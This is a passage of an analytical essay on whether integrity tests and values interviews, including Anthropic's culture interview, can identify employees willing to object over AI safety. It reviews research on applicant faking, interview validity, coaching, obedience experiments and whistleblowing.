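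There is a good case that people who score well on integrity tests would be willing to dissent. Conscientious people are dependable and take their duties seriously, and someone who would not steal from the storeroom may also refuse to sign a false safety report. Questions about theft have little to do with obedience. Sackett adds that ordinary personality questionnaires give more weight to conformity when they measure conscientiousness, while integrity tests give more to self-control, which a person needs to stand up to pressure. Even if all of this is true, an employer could not tell from a high score whether an employee follows rules because she thinks they are right or because a manager wrote them, since both kinds of employee will give many of the same answers.

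An AI company could make this mistake without using an integrity test. To check whether its culture interview works, it would naturally compare interview scores with records it already keeps, such as performance reviews and how long people stay. The scores could predict good reviews and long stays because the interview selects people who get on with their managers. To learn whether the interview selects people who will object, the company would have to record who objects, including people who object in private and people who turn out to be wrong.

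### How much applicants fake

Everything so far assumes that applicants answer more or less honestly. Researchers have measured faking in three ways, each with its own weakness.

The simplest way to study faking is to tell volunteers to fake. Sackett reports that people in such experiments raise their scores substantially on both overt and personality-based tests. Overt tests seem easier to fake, because someone who knows that a test is about honesty can guess which answers to give. It is much less obvious which answer an employer wants to a personality-based question, such as one about blushing.

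These experiments show how much people can fake, but real applicants may fake less because they are more cautious or more scrupulous. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. These gaps are smaller than those in experiments where researchers told people to fake. The pattern varied by job, with the largest gaps on different traits in sales, for instance. This suggests that applicants work out what a particular employer wants and exaggerate it.

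Applicants may score higher than non-applicants partly because the two groups really differ, and not only because applicants fake their answers. People who apply for sales jobs may be more outgoing than people who don't, and people who apply to Anthropic probably do worry more about AI than most engineers.

Testing the same people twice avoids this problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which people completed a questionnaire both as real applicants and when nothing depended on it. *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), a summary by the test provider ITB Academic Tests, reports that these people scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on extraversion as applicants. The rise in extraversion is four times the gap that Birkeland and colleagues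 found between applicants and non-applicants, so comparisons between groups may have missed a good deal of faking.

Hu and Connelly also found larger effects when people took the high-stakes test first. One possible reason is that people who have already answered honestly remember their answers and hesitate to contradict them on a later high-stakes test. Another is that people change after starting a job, so a lower score on a later test may reflect a small but real change.

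Averages also don't show how unevenly people fake. In *Do applicants fake?*, researchers asked people who had applied for a job to fill in the same questionnaire again, this time honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had detectably raised their scores as applicants, depending on how strict a statistical threshold the researchers used.

### Why the order of scores matters

If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, an employer that hires the top scorers would still hire the same people. Suppose three applicants would score 70, 65 and 50 if they answered honestly. If each exaggerates by 10 points, their ranking doesn't change. But if only the weakest candidate exaggerates, by 25 points, she finishes first with 75 and gets the job, even though the average score rises by less than when all three exaggerate.

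The average effect of faking is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022) gives an extreme example in which a hundred people apply for three jobs, and the only three who fake get the top three scores. Faking barely changes the average score but determines every hire. Exaggerated scores collect at the top of the list, so an employer is more exposed to faking when it hires a smaller share of applicants. Being more selective makes a valid screen more powerful, but it also increases the rewards of faking.

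Tett and Simonet (2021) point out in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* that people who would honestly score low have the most room to exaggerate. Someone who hardly thinks about AI safety can inflate their answers far more than someone who already cares intensely about it. In the worst case, the screen rejects the people it was meant to find and selects their opposites. Real applicants are not usually that strategic, and Watrin and colleagues note that faking changes their rank order less than it changes that of volunteers told to fake.

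If everyone's score rises equally, too many people will clear a fixed pass mark, but the employer can correct this by raising the mark. When only some applicants exaggerate, the employer can't correct for it unless it can tell who they are.

### The dispute over whether faking matters

Some psychologists think the worry about faking is misplaced. They argue that job applicants are supposed to present themselves well, and that those who can't may also do badly at work. Tett and Simonet, who disagree, collect several statements of this view. One psychologist said, "I am more concerned about the failure to fake." Another asked how someone unable to fake a personality item could work at Disney, smiling all day while children stamp on their feet.

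Robert Hogan and his colleagues hold that people are always managing their reputations, on questionnaires as well as at work. If the skill that produces a good score also produces a good reputation on the job, the score will predict performance even when the answers are untrue. Hogan's team found that rejected applicants who retook the same test six months later scored hardly any higher, although they had more reason to exaggerate. Other teams have found sizeable rises on a second attempt, so this result may not be typical. Better evidence for the theory comes from research on people's ability to work out what a selection exercise is meant to measure. That ability predicts both who gets hired and who performs well, even after researchers allow for intelligence.

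Tett and Simonet reply that a conscientiousness test that actually measures charm has failed to measure conscientiousness, however well it predicts. An employer who wants charm could test for it separately, but would still need to find out who is conscientious. They also cite studies in which people who faked on a conscientiousness scale later committed more misconduct at work. The findings on performance are mixed. In one study, people who faked sold more, and in another, faking made no difference to retail sales.

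The argument that faking shows a useful skill is much weaker for values screening than for Disney. A candidate who senses what the interviewer hopes to hear and says it has shown a talent for pleasing people in authority. That talent would help in most jobs, and might even help a dissenter persuade a sceptical manager. But a screen that rewards guessing the right answer could easily favour people who will never tell their managers anything unwelcome.

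Recent evidence supports the worry that faking weakens prediction in practice. In a 2025 meta-analysis, *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues compared the validity of personality tests when a job depended on the result and when nothing did. In matched studies, validity was 0.27 at low stakes and 0.12 at high stakes. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fifth of applicants would object and the company hires a tenth of all applicants. Every 100 hires would include about 35 objectors with a validity of 0.27, about 26 with a validity of 0.12, and 20 if the company hired at random. The drop in validity would therefore remove most of the benefit of screening.

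The gap was much smaller in the unmatched studies, 0.17 against 0.13, though they covered far more people. The matched comparison deserves more weight, because differences in tests, jobs and outcomes between studies can hide a real difference. Watrin and colleagues had looked only at conscientiousness and found 0.18 for existing employees and 0.14 for applicants, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. But only 10 of their 102 samples consisted of applicants, which they took as a sign that researchers seldom study the tests under the conditions in which employers use them.

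Studies disagree on whether integrity tests are less valid for applicants, as they should be if applicants fake their answers. Among studies that followed people over time, Ones and colleagues found a higher validity for applicants (0.41) than for existing employees (0.26). Sackett concludes from results of this kind that faking is not common enough to destroy the tests' validity. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a lower validity for applicants (0.15) than for employees (0.20), but could not rule out chance. A recent review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), concludes that faking reduces validity but leaves the tests with some useful predictive power. That seems right for employers who want less theft, but it is less reassuring for anyone screening for a rare and specific kind of courage, because the tests have little validity for that purpose even without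 faking.

### Forced-choice formats and other remedies

Attempts to detect faking after the test have mostly failed. Some questionnaires include statements that almost nobody could honestly accept, such as "I have never lied in my life", and treat agreement as a sign of faking. According to ITB Academic Tests, adjusting scores for these answers often fails to improve prediction and can make it worse. Warning applicants beforehand that the employer can detect deception works somewhat better. A meta-analysis by Moon and colleagues found that such warnings reduce faking by about 0.31 standard deviations. However, they may also frighten honest applicants who are hard on themselves, and an employer that claims it will catch every faker is making a false claim.

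Forced-choice tests are designed to make faking harder. On an ordinary questionnaire, an applicant can agree strongly with every flattering statement. A forced-choice item requires them to pick between two statements that look equally good, such as "I am a highly reliable team player" and "I am an effective problem-solver". Claiming more of one quality means claiming less of another, so applicants can't raise every score at once. A 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues found that people still fake on forced-choice tests, but generally less than on ordinary questionnaires.

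The forced-choice format can make applicants hard to compare. If each choice gives a point to one trait instead of another, every applicant ends up with the same total. The scores then show which traits are strongest within one person, but an employer needs to know which applicant has more of a given trait. Newer scoring methods use statistical models to recover some of that information.

Forced choice also depends on the two statements appealing equally to an applicant who wants the particular job. "I tell managers when I think they are wrong" and "I finish what I have agreed to do" might appeal equally at a bank, but at a company known for wanting people who push back, a well-prepared candidate knows which one to pick. Sackett describes a similar weakness in a third type of integrity test, which is disguised as a set of reasoning problems and resists faking well until people discover its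 purpose. One item asks why American cars have become more reliable, and an applicant who assumes that carmakers used to build bad cars on purpose, to sell spare parts, reveals a habit of suspecting others.

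## What a values interview can detect

Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer can ask a candidate what she meant and keep asking. Anthropic's interviewers rely on this. They also mix hypothetical questions ("How would you feel if the stock went to zero?") with questions about past conduct ("When did you defend an unpopular belief?"), which psychologists usually study separately. Nearly all the research on both kinds concerns later job performance, so it bears on dissent only indirectly.

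### Hypothetical questions and questions about the past

Employers who ask hypothetical questions assume that people will mostly do what they say they intend to do, while those who ask about the past assume that people will keep behaving as they have before. Huffcutt, in *Comparison of Situational and Behavior Description Interview Questions for Higher-Level Positions*, gives average validities of 0.46 for hypothetical questions and 0.57 for questions about the past. Like the 0.41 for integrity tests, these are corrected figures, so the raw correlations were lower.

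Questions about the past also seem to suit complex jobs better. *The impact of job complexity and study design*, a meta-analysis of 54 studies covering 5,536 people, found that hypothetical questions, but not questions about past conduct, are less valid for complex jobs. Validity was also about 0.10 lower for both kinds of question in studies that interviewed people first and measured their performance later, which is the order in any real hiring decision.

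Scores on the two kinds of question are only moderately correlated. Huffcutt, Weyhrauch and Culbertson (2017), in *A tale of two formats*, pooled results from 8,148 people who had answered both kinds, written to assess the same qualities. The correlation was 0.40, so one score accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the other. A candidate could easily give an admirable answer about the stock price without ever having stood up to anyone.

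A candidate who answers a hypothetical question well may be reporting a real intention, or she may be good at working out what the interviewer wants to hear. *Why Do Situational Interviews Predict Performance?* (Oostrom, Melchers and colleagues, 2015) tested both explanations on 101 students at a Dutch university, who went through a simulated selection for a sales manager's job. The students first said what they would do in 12 situations, such as a meeting with an employee who keeps shirking his duties. They then faced those situations on video, mixed with 12 new ones, and replied aloud to an actor speaking into the camera. They saw half of the videos that day and the rest two weeks later.

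The students largely did what they had said they would do. Raters scored the match between words and behaviour at 4.0 out of 5 on the same day and 3.5 after two weeks. But the interview predicted students' performance in new situations about as well as in familiar ones. If it had worked by capturing particular intentions, it should have predicted performance better in the familiar ones. The researchers also asked students to guess what each question was assessing. Those who guessed well scored higher in both the interview and the simulation, and this skill explained part, but not most, of the link between the two scores.

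Reading a situation well helps a sales manager, and the raters in this experiment rewarded the same behaviour on both occasions. But a company may reward a candidate for saying she would object and later want her to keep quiet.

The stock question is also weak because it asks how the candidate would *feel*. Oostrom and colleagues could compare what students said they would do with what they did, but nobody can check a predicted feeling about a hypothetical crash that way.

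A candidate can fake an answer to a hypothetical question if she knows which answer the company prefers. To fake an answer about her past, she also needs a story, which she can invent, embellish or borrow from a colleague. An invented story has to include people, dates and consequences that somebody could in principle check, although the interviewer cannot do so during the conversation.

Questions about the past can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. A 24-year-old engineer may never have had a reason to defy a manager, so her lack of examples is weak evidence about her courage. Someone who has defied every manager she has had could be principled or just quarrelsome. A candidate who reported her last employer must describe its wrongdoing to a prospective employer, and Exponent warns applicants to Anthropic against being "overly critical of past employers or teams". If interviewers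 mark people down for this, they may reject some of the candidates with the best evidence of willingness to dissent.

### Students who interviewed twice

Most applicants fake to some degree. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues) cites one study in which 81 percent of job applicants admitted telling at least one lie in their last interview, and another in which at least 93 percent had used some faking tactic. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the tactics include leaving out unflattering facts. They also include expressing "beliefs, values or attitudes held by the interviewer", the kind of faking that matters most for a values screen.

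Far fewer researchers have measured what faking does to interview scores. Buehl and colleagues gave 111 psychology students at a German university the same 20-question interview twice, at least ten days apart. In one session, a master's student interviewed them in a departmental kitchen, used first names and asked for truthful answers, which she promised to keep confidential. In the other, they dressed for a formal interview and met a faculty member in a conference room. They imagined they were applying for an attractive master's programme, and the top 5 percent won €50 each. The researchers asked them to make the best possible impression in this session, without telling them to lie. The researchers also varied which session came first.

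The average score rose from 3.20 in the honest interview to 3.62 in the applicant interview, on a five-point scale. The gain was well over one standard deviation (Buehl and colleagues give 1.49 in one place and 1.26 in another). Two earlier experiments had compared different groups of people, and one found a gain of 0.54 while the other found none. Buehl and colleagues suspect that some participants in those experiments' honest groups were still trying to impress.

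Another result is more worrying for an employer. Faking harms selection by changing how candidates rank, and the students' honest scores and applicant scores correlated at only 0.32. The students who scored highest when answering honestly were often not those who scored highest as applicants. Some of this reordering would have happened without faking, because people's answers vary from one interview to the next and the interviewers were different.

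Ability had little effect on how much students gained. Gains correlated at 0.18 with scores on a short intelligence test and at 0.16 with skill at guessing what the questions assessed. Each correlation accounts for about 3 percent of the variation, and neither would be statistically significant by the usual, stricter test. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 studies of personality questionnaires and found that more intelligent people present more favourable personalities when selection is at stake. But among real applicants, the correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness scores was only about 0.08. AI companies attract very able applicants, but on this evidence intelligence alone does not make someone much better at faking.

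Faking did not simply make the interview worse at prediction. Its effect depended on what the researchers were trying to predict.

| What the interview predicted | Honest interview | Applicant interview |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Fellow students' ratings of academic performance | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Citizenship behaviour | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Citizenship behaviour means helping others and supporting the organisation beyond what one's role requires, such as encouraging a fellow student who feels low. Buehl and colleagues explain the pattern by the pressure of the situation. In a job interview, everyone can tell what sort of answer to give, so scores depend less on personality and more on ability. In line with this, personality accounted for 20 percent of the variation in scores when people answered honestly, but only 5 percent when they answered as applicants, and the smaller figure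 could be due to chance.

Dissent probably resembles citizenship more than it resembles grades, since it is voluntary and depends more on motivation than on skill. If so, putting a job at stake may remove most of what an interview could reveal about future dissent. The comparison is imperfect, because citizenship includes showing support for the organisation, which a dissenter may have to withhold. The students also rated their own citizenship, so frankness on both measures could have inflated the 0.51.

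The faculty member also nodded more and kept less closely to the script than the master's student did. When Buehl and colleagues adjusted for this, the pattern held, although the difference in predicting grades narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Interviewers' judgments of fit

Even if candidates answered honestly, interviewers would still have to judge their values correctly. *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions* (Cable and Judge, 1997) tested this on real recruitment at an American university. Recruiters sorted a list of 40 values twice, first to describe an applicant they had just interviewed and then, months later, to describe their own organisation. The applicants sorted the same list to describe themselves. As in a forced-choice test, nobody could claim every value equally.

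Cable and Judge had two measures for each of 93 applicant-interviewer pairs. The actual match was how similar the organisation's values were to those the applicant reported. The perceived match was how similar the organisation's values were to those the interviewer attributed to the applicant. The two measures correlated at 0.23, so interviewers did better than chance, but their perceptions accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the actual match.

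Interviewers nevertheless relied on those perceptions. Their overall rating of how well an applicant fitted the organisation correlated at 0.64 with the perceived match but only 0.16 with the actual match, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The rating also correlated at 0.51 with how much the interviewer liked the applicant. Employers acted on these ratings. They made no job offers to applicants in the bottom two of five categories of fit, but made offers to 48 percent of those in the second-highest category and 80 percent of the few in the highest.

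An applicant's account of her own values can be wrong, and some interviewers may have recognized when an applicant described herself too favorably. Cable and Judge acknowledge this when they say that interviewers' inferences are often inaccurate "at least from applicants' perspectives". The recruiters were also hiring for ordinary corporate jobs, and few would have spent most of an hour on ethics.

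In an earlier study, *Judgments of Fit in the Selection Process*, Adkins and colleagues (1994) measured the values of recruiters, organisations and applicants in interviews at a university placement centre. More awkwardly for values screening, recruiters' judgments of fit were related to how closely an applicant's values resembled the recruiter's own, but not detectably to how closely they resembled the organisation's, as the recruiter described them. Neither kind of resemblance affected who got a second interview, so recruiters' preference for people like themselves may have had little effect at that early stage.

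If interviewers prefer candidates like themselves, that preference would matter more at Anthropic, where the culture interview can decide the outcome. Its interviewers are employees from many departments, so a candidate might pass with one and fail with another. On average, though, they would choose people who resemble the current staff. That would preserve a willingness to dissent if the interviewers already have it, but could not create it.

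*I Know What I Want When I See It*, a study of interviewer training, found that training can help interviewers judge more accurately whether values match. It also found that people are better at noticing that a candidate lacks a value than at confirming that she holds it. If this holds for safety values, a culture interview could be reasonably good at rejecting people who don't care about AI risk but much worse at identifying those who would take a personal risk over it.

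### Coaching and rehearsed scepticism

Applicants can pay to learn what the interviewers are looking for. Bloomberg reported that successful users of one coaching service spent an average of $4,600 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews. That figure is a poor guide to what applicants in general spend. Coaches charge $170 to $550 an hour, so $4,600 buys roughly 8 to 27 hours.

Applicants can easily justify the expense of coaching. Axios quoted Aline Lerner, founder of the preparation company Interviewing.io, as saying, "Spend a few thousand dollars, and now your salary goes up by $200,000". Pelaez, whose firm also sells coaching, recommends three or four sessions for about $500 in total and promises a hundredfold return. Applicants can also rehearse without a coach. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* invites them to practise their answers with Claude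 and to ask it for a study guide that includes AI safety concepts.

Much of the advice concerns how to seem unrehearsed. Pelaez tells candidates to avoid sounding scripted, but also gives them a five-part framework for structuring their stories. She recommends discussing an ethical dilemma that made them uncomfortable, because seeming "too perfect" can count against them. A candidate whose account appears on Exponent suggests practising how to talk about feelings "instead of only explaining the logic", and advises being "a little skeptical" rather than praising the mission in general terms.

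An interviewer can learn something from an applicant's scepticism only if real sceptics are more likely to express it than other applicants. Suppose that 10 of every 100 applicants would really challenge the company, and that all 10 criticise it in the interview. If only 9 of the other 90 do the same, about half of the critics are genuine. If coaching leads 45 of the 90 to offer a criticism, fewer than one critic in five is genuine. If all 90 learn to do it, 10 percent of the critics are genuine, the same share as among all applicants, so the interviewer learns nothing from hearing a criticism.

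The interviewer could respond by looking for harsher or more original criticism, but coaches will learn about that too. Candidates also learn how much scepticism is welcome. Someone who thinks Anthropic should stop training new models disagrees with the company more seriously than someone who questions one of its methods, and she may reasonably conclude that saying so would lose her the job. The interview may then select for criticism the company is comfortable hearing.

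Candidates can prepare without faking their answers. Coaching can help an honest but nervous candidate remember a true story and tell it clearly, and Exponent advises applicants to build an "honest story bank". Someone who reads about AI risk to pass an interview may also come away worried about it. Nobody has published a comparison of coached and uncoached candidates for the culture interview, so we don't know how much coaching changes the results.

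### Follow-up questions and references

Defenders of the culture interview can reply that candidates can rarely sustain a rehearsed answer through several minutes of questioning. Pelaez says that interviewers ask long follow-ups to check that a candidate's values are genuine. This is plausible, because a person who invents an answer has to keep it consistent with everything else the interviewer knows and think of new details within seconds, while controlling her expression. Someone who really challenged her manager can say who else was in the room, what the manager replied and what happened to her afterwards.

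There is little evidence on follow-up questions, but a 2007 study by Levashina and Campion, cited by Buehl and colleagues, found that they increased faking, as did hypothetical questions. One possible reason is that each follow-up reveals more about what the interviewer cares about. Pelaez tells candidates to listen for this, because the framing of a question often contains "a subtle clue". Candidates who fake more may not be more successful at it, since under pressure they may exaggerate and get caught. But interviewers are generally poor at detecting faking, and experienced interviewers do not seem to be any better at it.

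*The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) reports that 12 meta-analyses all found structured interviews superior to unstructured ones. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* describes later work in which structured interviews were the strongest predictor. Structure includes asking every applicant the same questions, scoring each answer against written examples and limiting follow-ups. Anthropic's interviewers work from suggested questions and probe at length, so they give up at least part of this structure. They seem careful in other respects. The candidate on Exponent met trainee observers in three separate interviews and took this as a sign that the company works hard to make its interviewers' judgments consistent.

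It may not be possible to combine all the benefits of a structured interview with those of a values interview. Cable and Judge point out that interviews built around the tasks of a job tend to exclude the impressions of character that a values interview is supposed to collect. They suggest building the structure around the organisation's culture instead. An AI company could do this by asking every candidate about a time when she opposed a decision and scoring the answer on what she risked and whether she persisted. Levashina and colleagues note that structured interviews have predicted ethical behaviour, so such an interview might do better than the general evidence on values and fit suggests.

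References are harder to fake than interview answers, because a former colleague who saw the dispute can confirm or deny the story. The employer would have to ask about the dispute specifically, since a general reference mostly shows whether the candidate was good at her job and pleasant to work with. It would also need to speak to someone other than the manager she defied, who may remember her as a nuisance. Because candidates choose their referees and some disputes are confidential, the employer could verify only some of the true stories.

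### How much a weak screen can change

Even a poor screen might be worth having if a few more dissenters would make a difference. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants would dissent when the occasion arose, and that the company hires the 5 percent who score highest in its interview. Suppose also that the interview's validity is either 0.12 or 0.27, the figures Loy and colleagues found for personality tests with and without a job at stake, respectively. Both figures are borrowed from research on job performance, because nobody has measured how well any interview predicts dissent.

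The calculation for a validity of 0.12 again assumes bell curves and has four steps.

1. The 10 percent of applicants who would dissent are those whose willingness lies at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average.
2. The 5 percent whom the company hires have interview scores that average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Multiplying 2.06 by the validity of 0.12 gives 0.25, so the average hire is 0.25 standard deviations more willing to dissent than the average applicant.
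4. The threshold for dissent is therefore 1.28 minus 0.25, or 1.03, standard deviations above the average hire. About 15 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

With a validity of 0.27, the same steps give about 24 percent of hires who would dissent, or 23 percent after correcting for the fact that hires differ from one another slightly less than applicants do. With a validity of zero, 10 percent of hires would dissent, the same share as among applicants. Even with 0.46, the corrected figure for hypothetical questions, only about 36 percent would.

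Whether the rise from 10 to 15 percent matters depends on how many people have to act. Suppose that five employees know about a dangerous flaw in a model and each decides independently whether to object. If each has a 10 percent chance of objecting, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one objects is 41 percent. If each has a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one objects rises to 56 percent. The last column of the table also assumes independent decisions, but for a team of 20 that can stop a project only if at least half refuse to work.

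| Validity | Hires who would dissent | At least one of five objects | At least ten of twenty refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 41% | About 1 in 140,000 |
| 0.12 | 15% | 56% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.27 | 23% | 73% | About 1 in 130 |

A weak screen could therefore make a difference to reporting, because one person with good evidence can alert a board or a regulator. It would do very little for mass refusal, because the odds of ten refusals, though much higher in relative terms, remain tiny even at the higher validity.

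However, colleagues don't decide independently, because they talk to each other, share a manager and can see who has already spoken. If all five employees always did the same thing, the chance of an objection would rise only from 10 to 15 percent, so the table probably overstates how much a screen increases reporting. It also understates how often mass refusals happen, because one person's refusal can persuade others to join. Whether ten people refuse together may depend more on how the first refusal goes than on their interview answers.

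## Do people who say they would object actually object?

A candidate who sincerely says in an interview that she would oppose an unsafe decision could still be wrong about herself. Few people have had to defy an employer over something serious, so most are guessing when they say what they would do.

### The sensory deprivation experiment

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes an experiment that Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and a colleague had published five years earlier. A stern, formally dressed experimenter met Dutch university students one at a time and said that, in his research on sensory deprivation, he had recently kept six people in complete isolation for 24 hours. He said that all of them had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when a couple of them asked him to stop. He now wanted to run a similar study on students from the participant's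 college, without telling them the risks, and he asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message to recruit them. Participants who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a research ethics committee form, available in the room, and post it in a mailbox.

Of the 149 students, 77 percent wrote the message, 14 percent refused, and 9 percent reported the experimenter. The researchers also described the situation to a separate group of 138 people, and only 4 percent of them said they would write the message.

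The researchers had also given participants a questionnaire on the six HEXACO personality traits: honesty-humility (being fair and sincere), emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. They found no significant differences in these traits between the students who complied, those who refused and those who reported.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because only about 14 students reported the experimenter. Comparing them with the 114 or so who complied would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. In *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024) found two moderate correlations with reporting, 0.23 for openness and −0.25 for emotionality. The whistleblowers may therefore have been more open-minded and less fearful. The correlation for honesty-humility, which one might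 expect to matter most, was 0.02.

The experiment differs from a workplace in ways that could make employees either more or less likely to object than the students were. The students had a few minutes to respond to one request from a stranger. Employees often have days to think and colleagues to consult, but they also have a salary and a career to lose. The students were not selected for caring about research ethics, whereas values screening rests on the hope that people who care unusually strongly will behave differently.

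For an interviewer, the predictions are more troubling than the obedience, because if nearly everyone says they would object, the interviewer can't use the answer to tell who will. If an interviewer had asked these students the question and rejected the 4 percent who said they would comply, the share of objectors would have risen only from 23 to 24 percent, even if every true objector passed. A good interviewer would listen for more than a yes or no. But different people made the predictions and faced the request, so the experiment can't show whether those who predicted defiance most firmly would have been most likely to defy. In Oostrom and colleagues' simulation, students mostly did what they had said they would do, but the exercise tested how they would handle a sales manager's job, not whether they would defy someone in charge.

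### What two other students changed

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo then ran a similar experiment with 600 students at the University of Palermo, in six groups of 100. This time they recorded only whether students refused. The experimenter admitted he was a little worried, but said his career would outweigh a human being's safety. He left each student alone for two minutes before asking for the message.

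| What the students faced | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 21% |
| A written description, with a question about what they would do | 86% |
| The request, after two other students in the room had objected | 76% |
| The request, plus a demand to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| The request, just after they had refused a professor's unethical favour | 42% |
| The request, with news that the previous student had refused | 26% |

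Asking people what they would do suggests that something is wrong, which may have influenced the answers of the 86 percent. That could explain part of the gap between 86 and 21 percent, but probably not most of it.

Seeing others refuse made the largest difference. When the two other students, who were actors, called the research unethical and refused to write the message, most of the real participants refused too. One later admitted wanting to write it, "but the two girls did not want to". Another, in the group that had to attend meetings, thought the research was valuable and refused because of the meetings. A refusal that looks principled can therefore come from someone who would have complied in other circumstances.

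These results suggest that a weak screen might still be useful. If two early objectors can lead most of a room to object, hiring a few more could matter much more than it would if colleagues decided independently. But colleagues probably need to see the objection happen, so an engineer who complains to her manager in private is unlikely to have this effect. Students who only heard that someone else had refused were barely more likely to refuse, and the difference could be due to chance.

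Bocchiaro and Zimbardo found one personal trait that predicted refusal. Students who refused scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to established authorities, hostility towards people those authorities target, and attachment to convention. Moving from the highest score in the sample to the lowest would multiply the odds of refusing (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying) by about 7, while the presence of the two actors multiplied them by nearly 13. Students filled in the questionnaire after they had decided, so having just complied may have made some of them readier to agree that people should do as they are told.

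### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

Evidence that values matter more than this comes from people who had seen wrongdoing at work. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of the 3,770 who had seen wrongdoing in the past year, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 had told nobody. Dungan and colleagues left out the rest, most of whom had told only friends, family or co-workers, so the findings on actual reporting rest on about 3,100 people.

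The survey also asked about pay, managers, training and fear of retaliation. Dungan and colleagues grouped the questions into 14 scores and tested them together, so each result accounts for the other 13. They measured concern for others by averaging employees' answers to five statements. One is "Meaningful public service is important to me", and another is that the employee would stand up for other people's rights even at the risk of ridicule. The table shows the main results for whether employees reported what they saw.

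| One point higher on | Change in the odds of reporting |
|---|---|
| Concern for others | +32% |
| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | +16% |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | +13% |
| Worry about disloyalty and harm to colleagues | −12% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about seriousness or proof | −17% |
| Fear of reprisal | None detected |
| Education by the employer about reporting | None detected |

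Concern for others had the largest effect of the 14 scores, and it raised the chance of reporting. Worry about disloyalty, the other moral score, lowered it. Even the largest effect is modest. In the comparison, 57 percent of employees had reported. One more point of concern for others, on a five-point scale, would raise the chance of reporting from 57 to about 64 percent. This corresponds very roughly to a selection test with a validity of 0.14. In the earlier example, a validity of 0.12 raised the share of dissenters among new hires from 10 to 15 percent.

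A more serious problem is that employees described their values and their past conduct in the same survey, so those who had reported wrongdoing had a reason to describe themselves as people who stand up for others. The statement about risking ridicule also comes close to describing whistleblowing. To address this, Dungan and colleagues ran a second study, in which 150 workers answered questions about their values before they knew that whistleblowing would come up. Concern for others and loyalty were again the strongest predictors, and the only significant ones. But these workers only said what they would do in a hypothetical case, so neither study measured people's values before they faced a real decision to report.

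An experiment gives some reason to think that values can cause people to report misconduct. Dungan and colleagues describe earlier work in which they led people to favour fairness over loyalty, and those people then reported more misconduct in an online marketplace. If a brief exercise can do that, an employer might also make staff more or less willing to report after hiring them.

Federal employees were also mostly reporting problems unlike those that worry people at AI companies. Sixty percent of cases involved waste, such as badly managed programmes, and only 4 percent involved a danger to public health or safety. About four in five of those who reported a problem went no further than their own managers or their agency's inspector general. The survey is therefore better evidence about who raises a problem internally than about who would report a dangerous model to a regulator.

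### Asking about personality first

A proper test of screening would measure people's values when they apply, wait for something to go wrong, and record who objects. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, knew of no study that had measured people before anyone knew which of them would become whistleblowers.

The closest substitute, Fischer's *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, took the two measurements a week apart. Its 724 participants first completed the HEXACO personality questionnaire. When they returned, they read a scenario and imagined being a doctor who sees hospital management cutting costs, overcrowding the wards and discharging patients very early. They then chose whether to disclose this, and whether to do so inside or outside the hospital.

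Fischer predicted that people high in honesty-humility would be more likely to disclose. They were slightly more likely to, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. All six traits together accounted for 3 percent of the variation in the decision. More emotional people were, if anything, more likely to disclose, but the Dutch whistleblowers showed the opposite pattern, so neither result deserves much trust. But people who scored higher on honesty-humility did prefer to report inside the hospital, which might suit an employer better than it suits the public.

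Personality could matter more in real cases than in an online scenario, because real reporting takes courage. It could also matter less, because fear and pressure may affect everyone. A laboratory game gives some support to the first possibility. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) let employees in the game report managers who had misused money meant for charity, although reporting cost both the employee and the manager money. Of 111 managers, 88 misused the money, and 33 employees reported it. Employees who scored higher on honesty-humility were more likely to report, with a correlation that Fischer and colleagues put at 0.30. That correlation is relatively large but leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the participants were risking small sums rather than their jobs.

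### Intentions and real reports

Researchers often study hypothetical reporting because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. The characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to intending to report than to actually reporting. An employer that designed an interview around research on intentions would therefore overestimate how well the interview predicts actual reporting.

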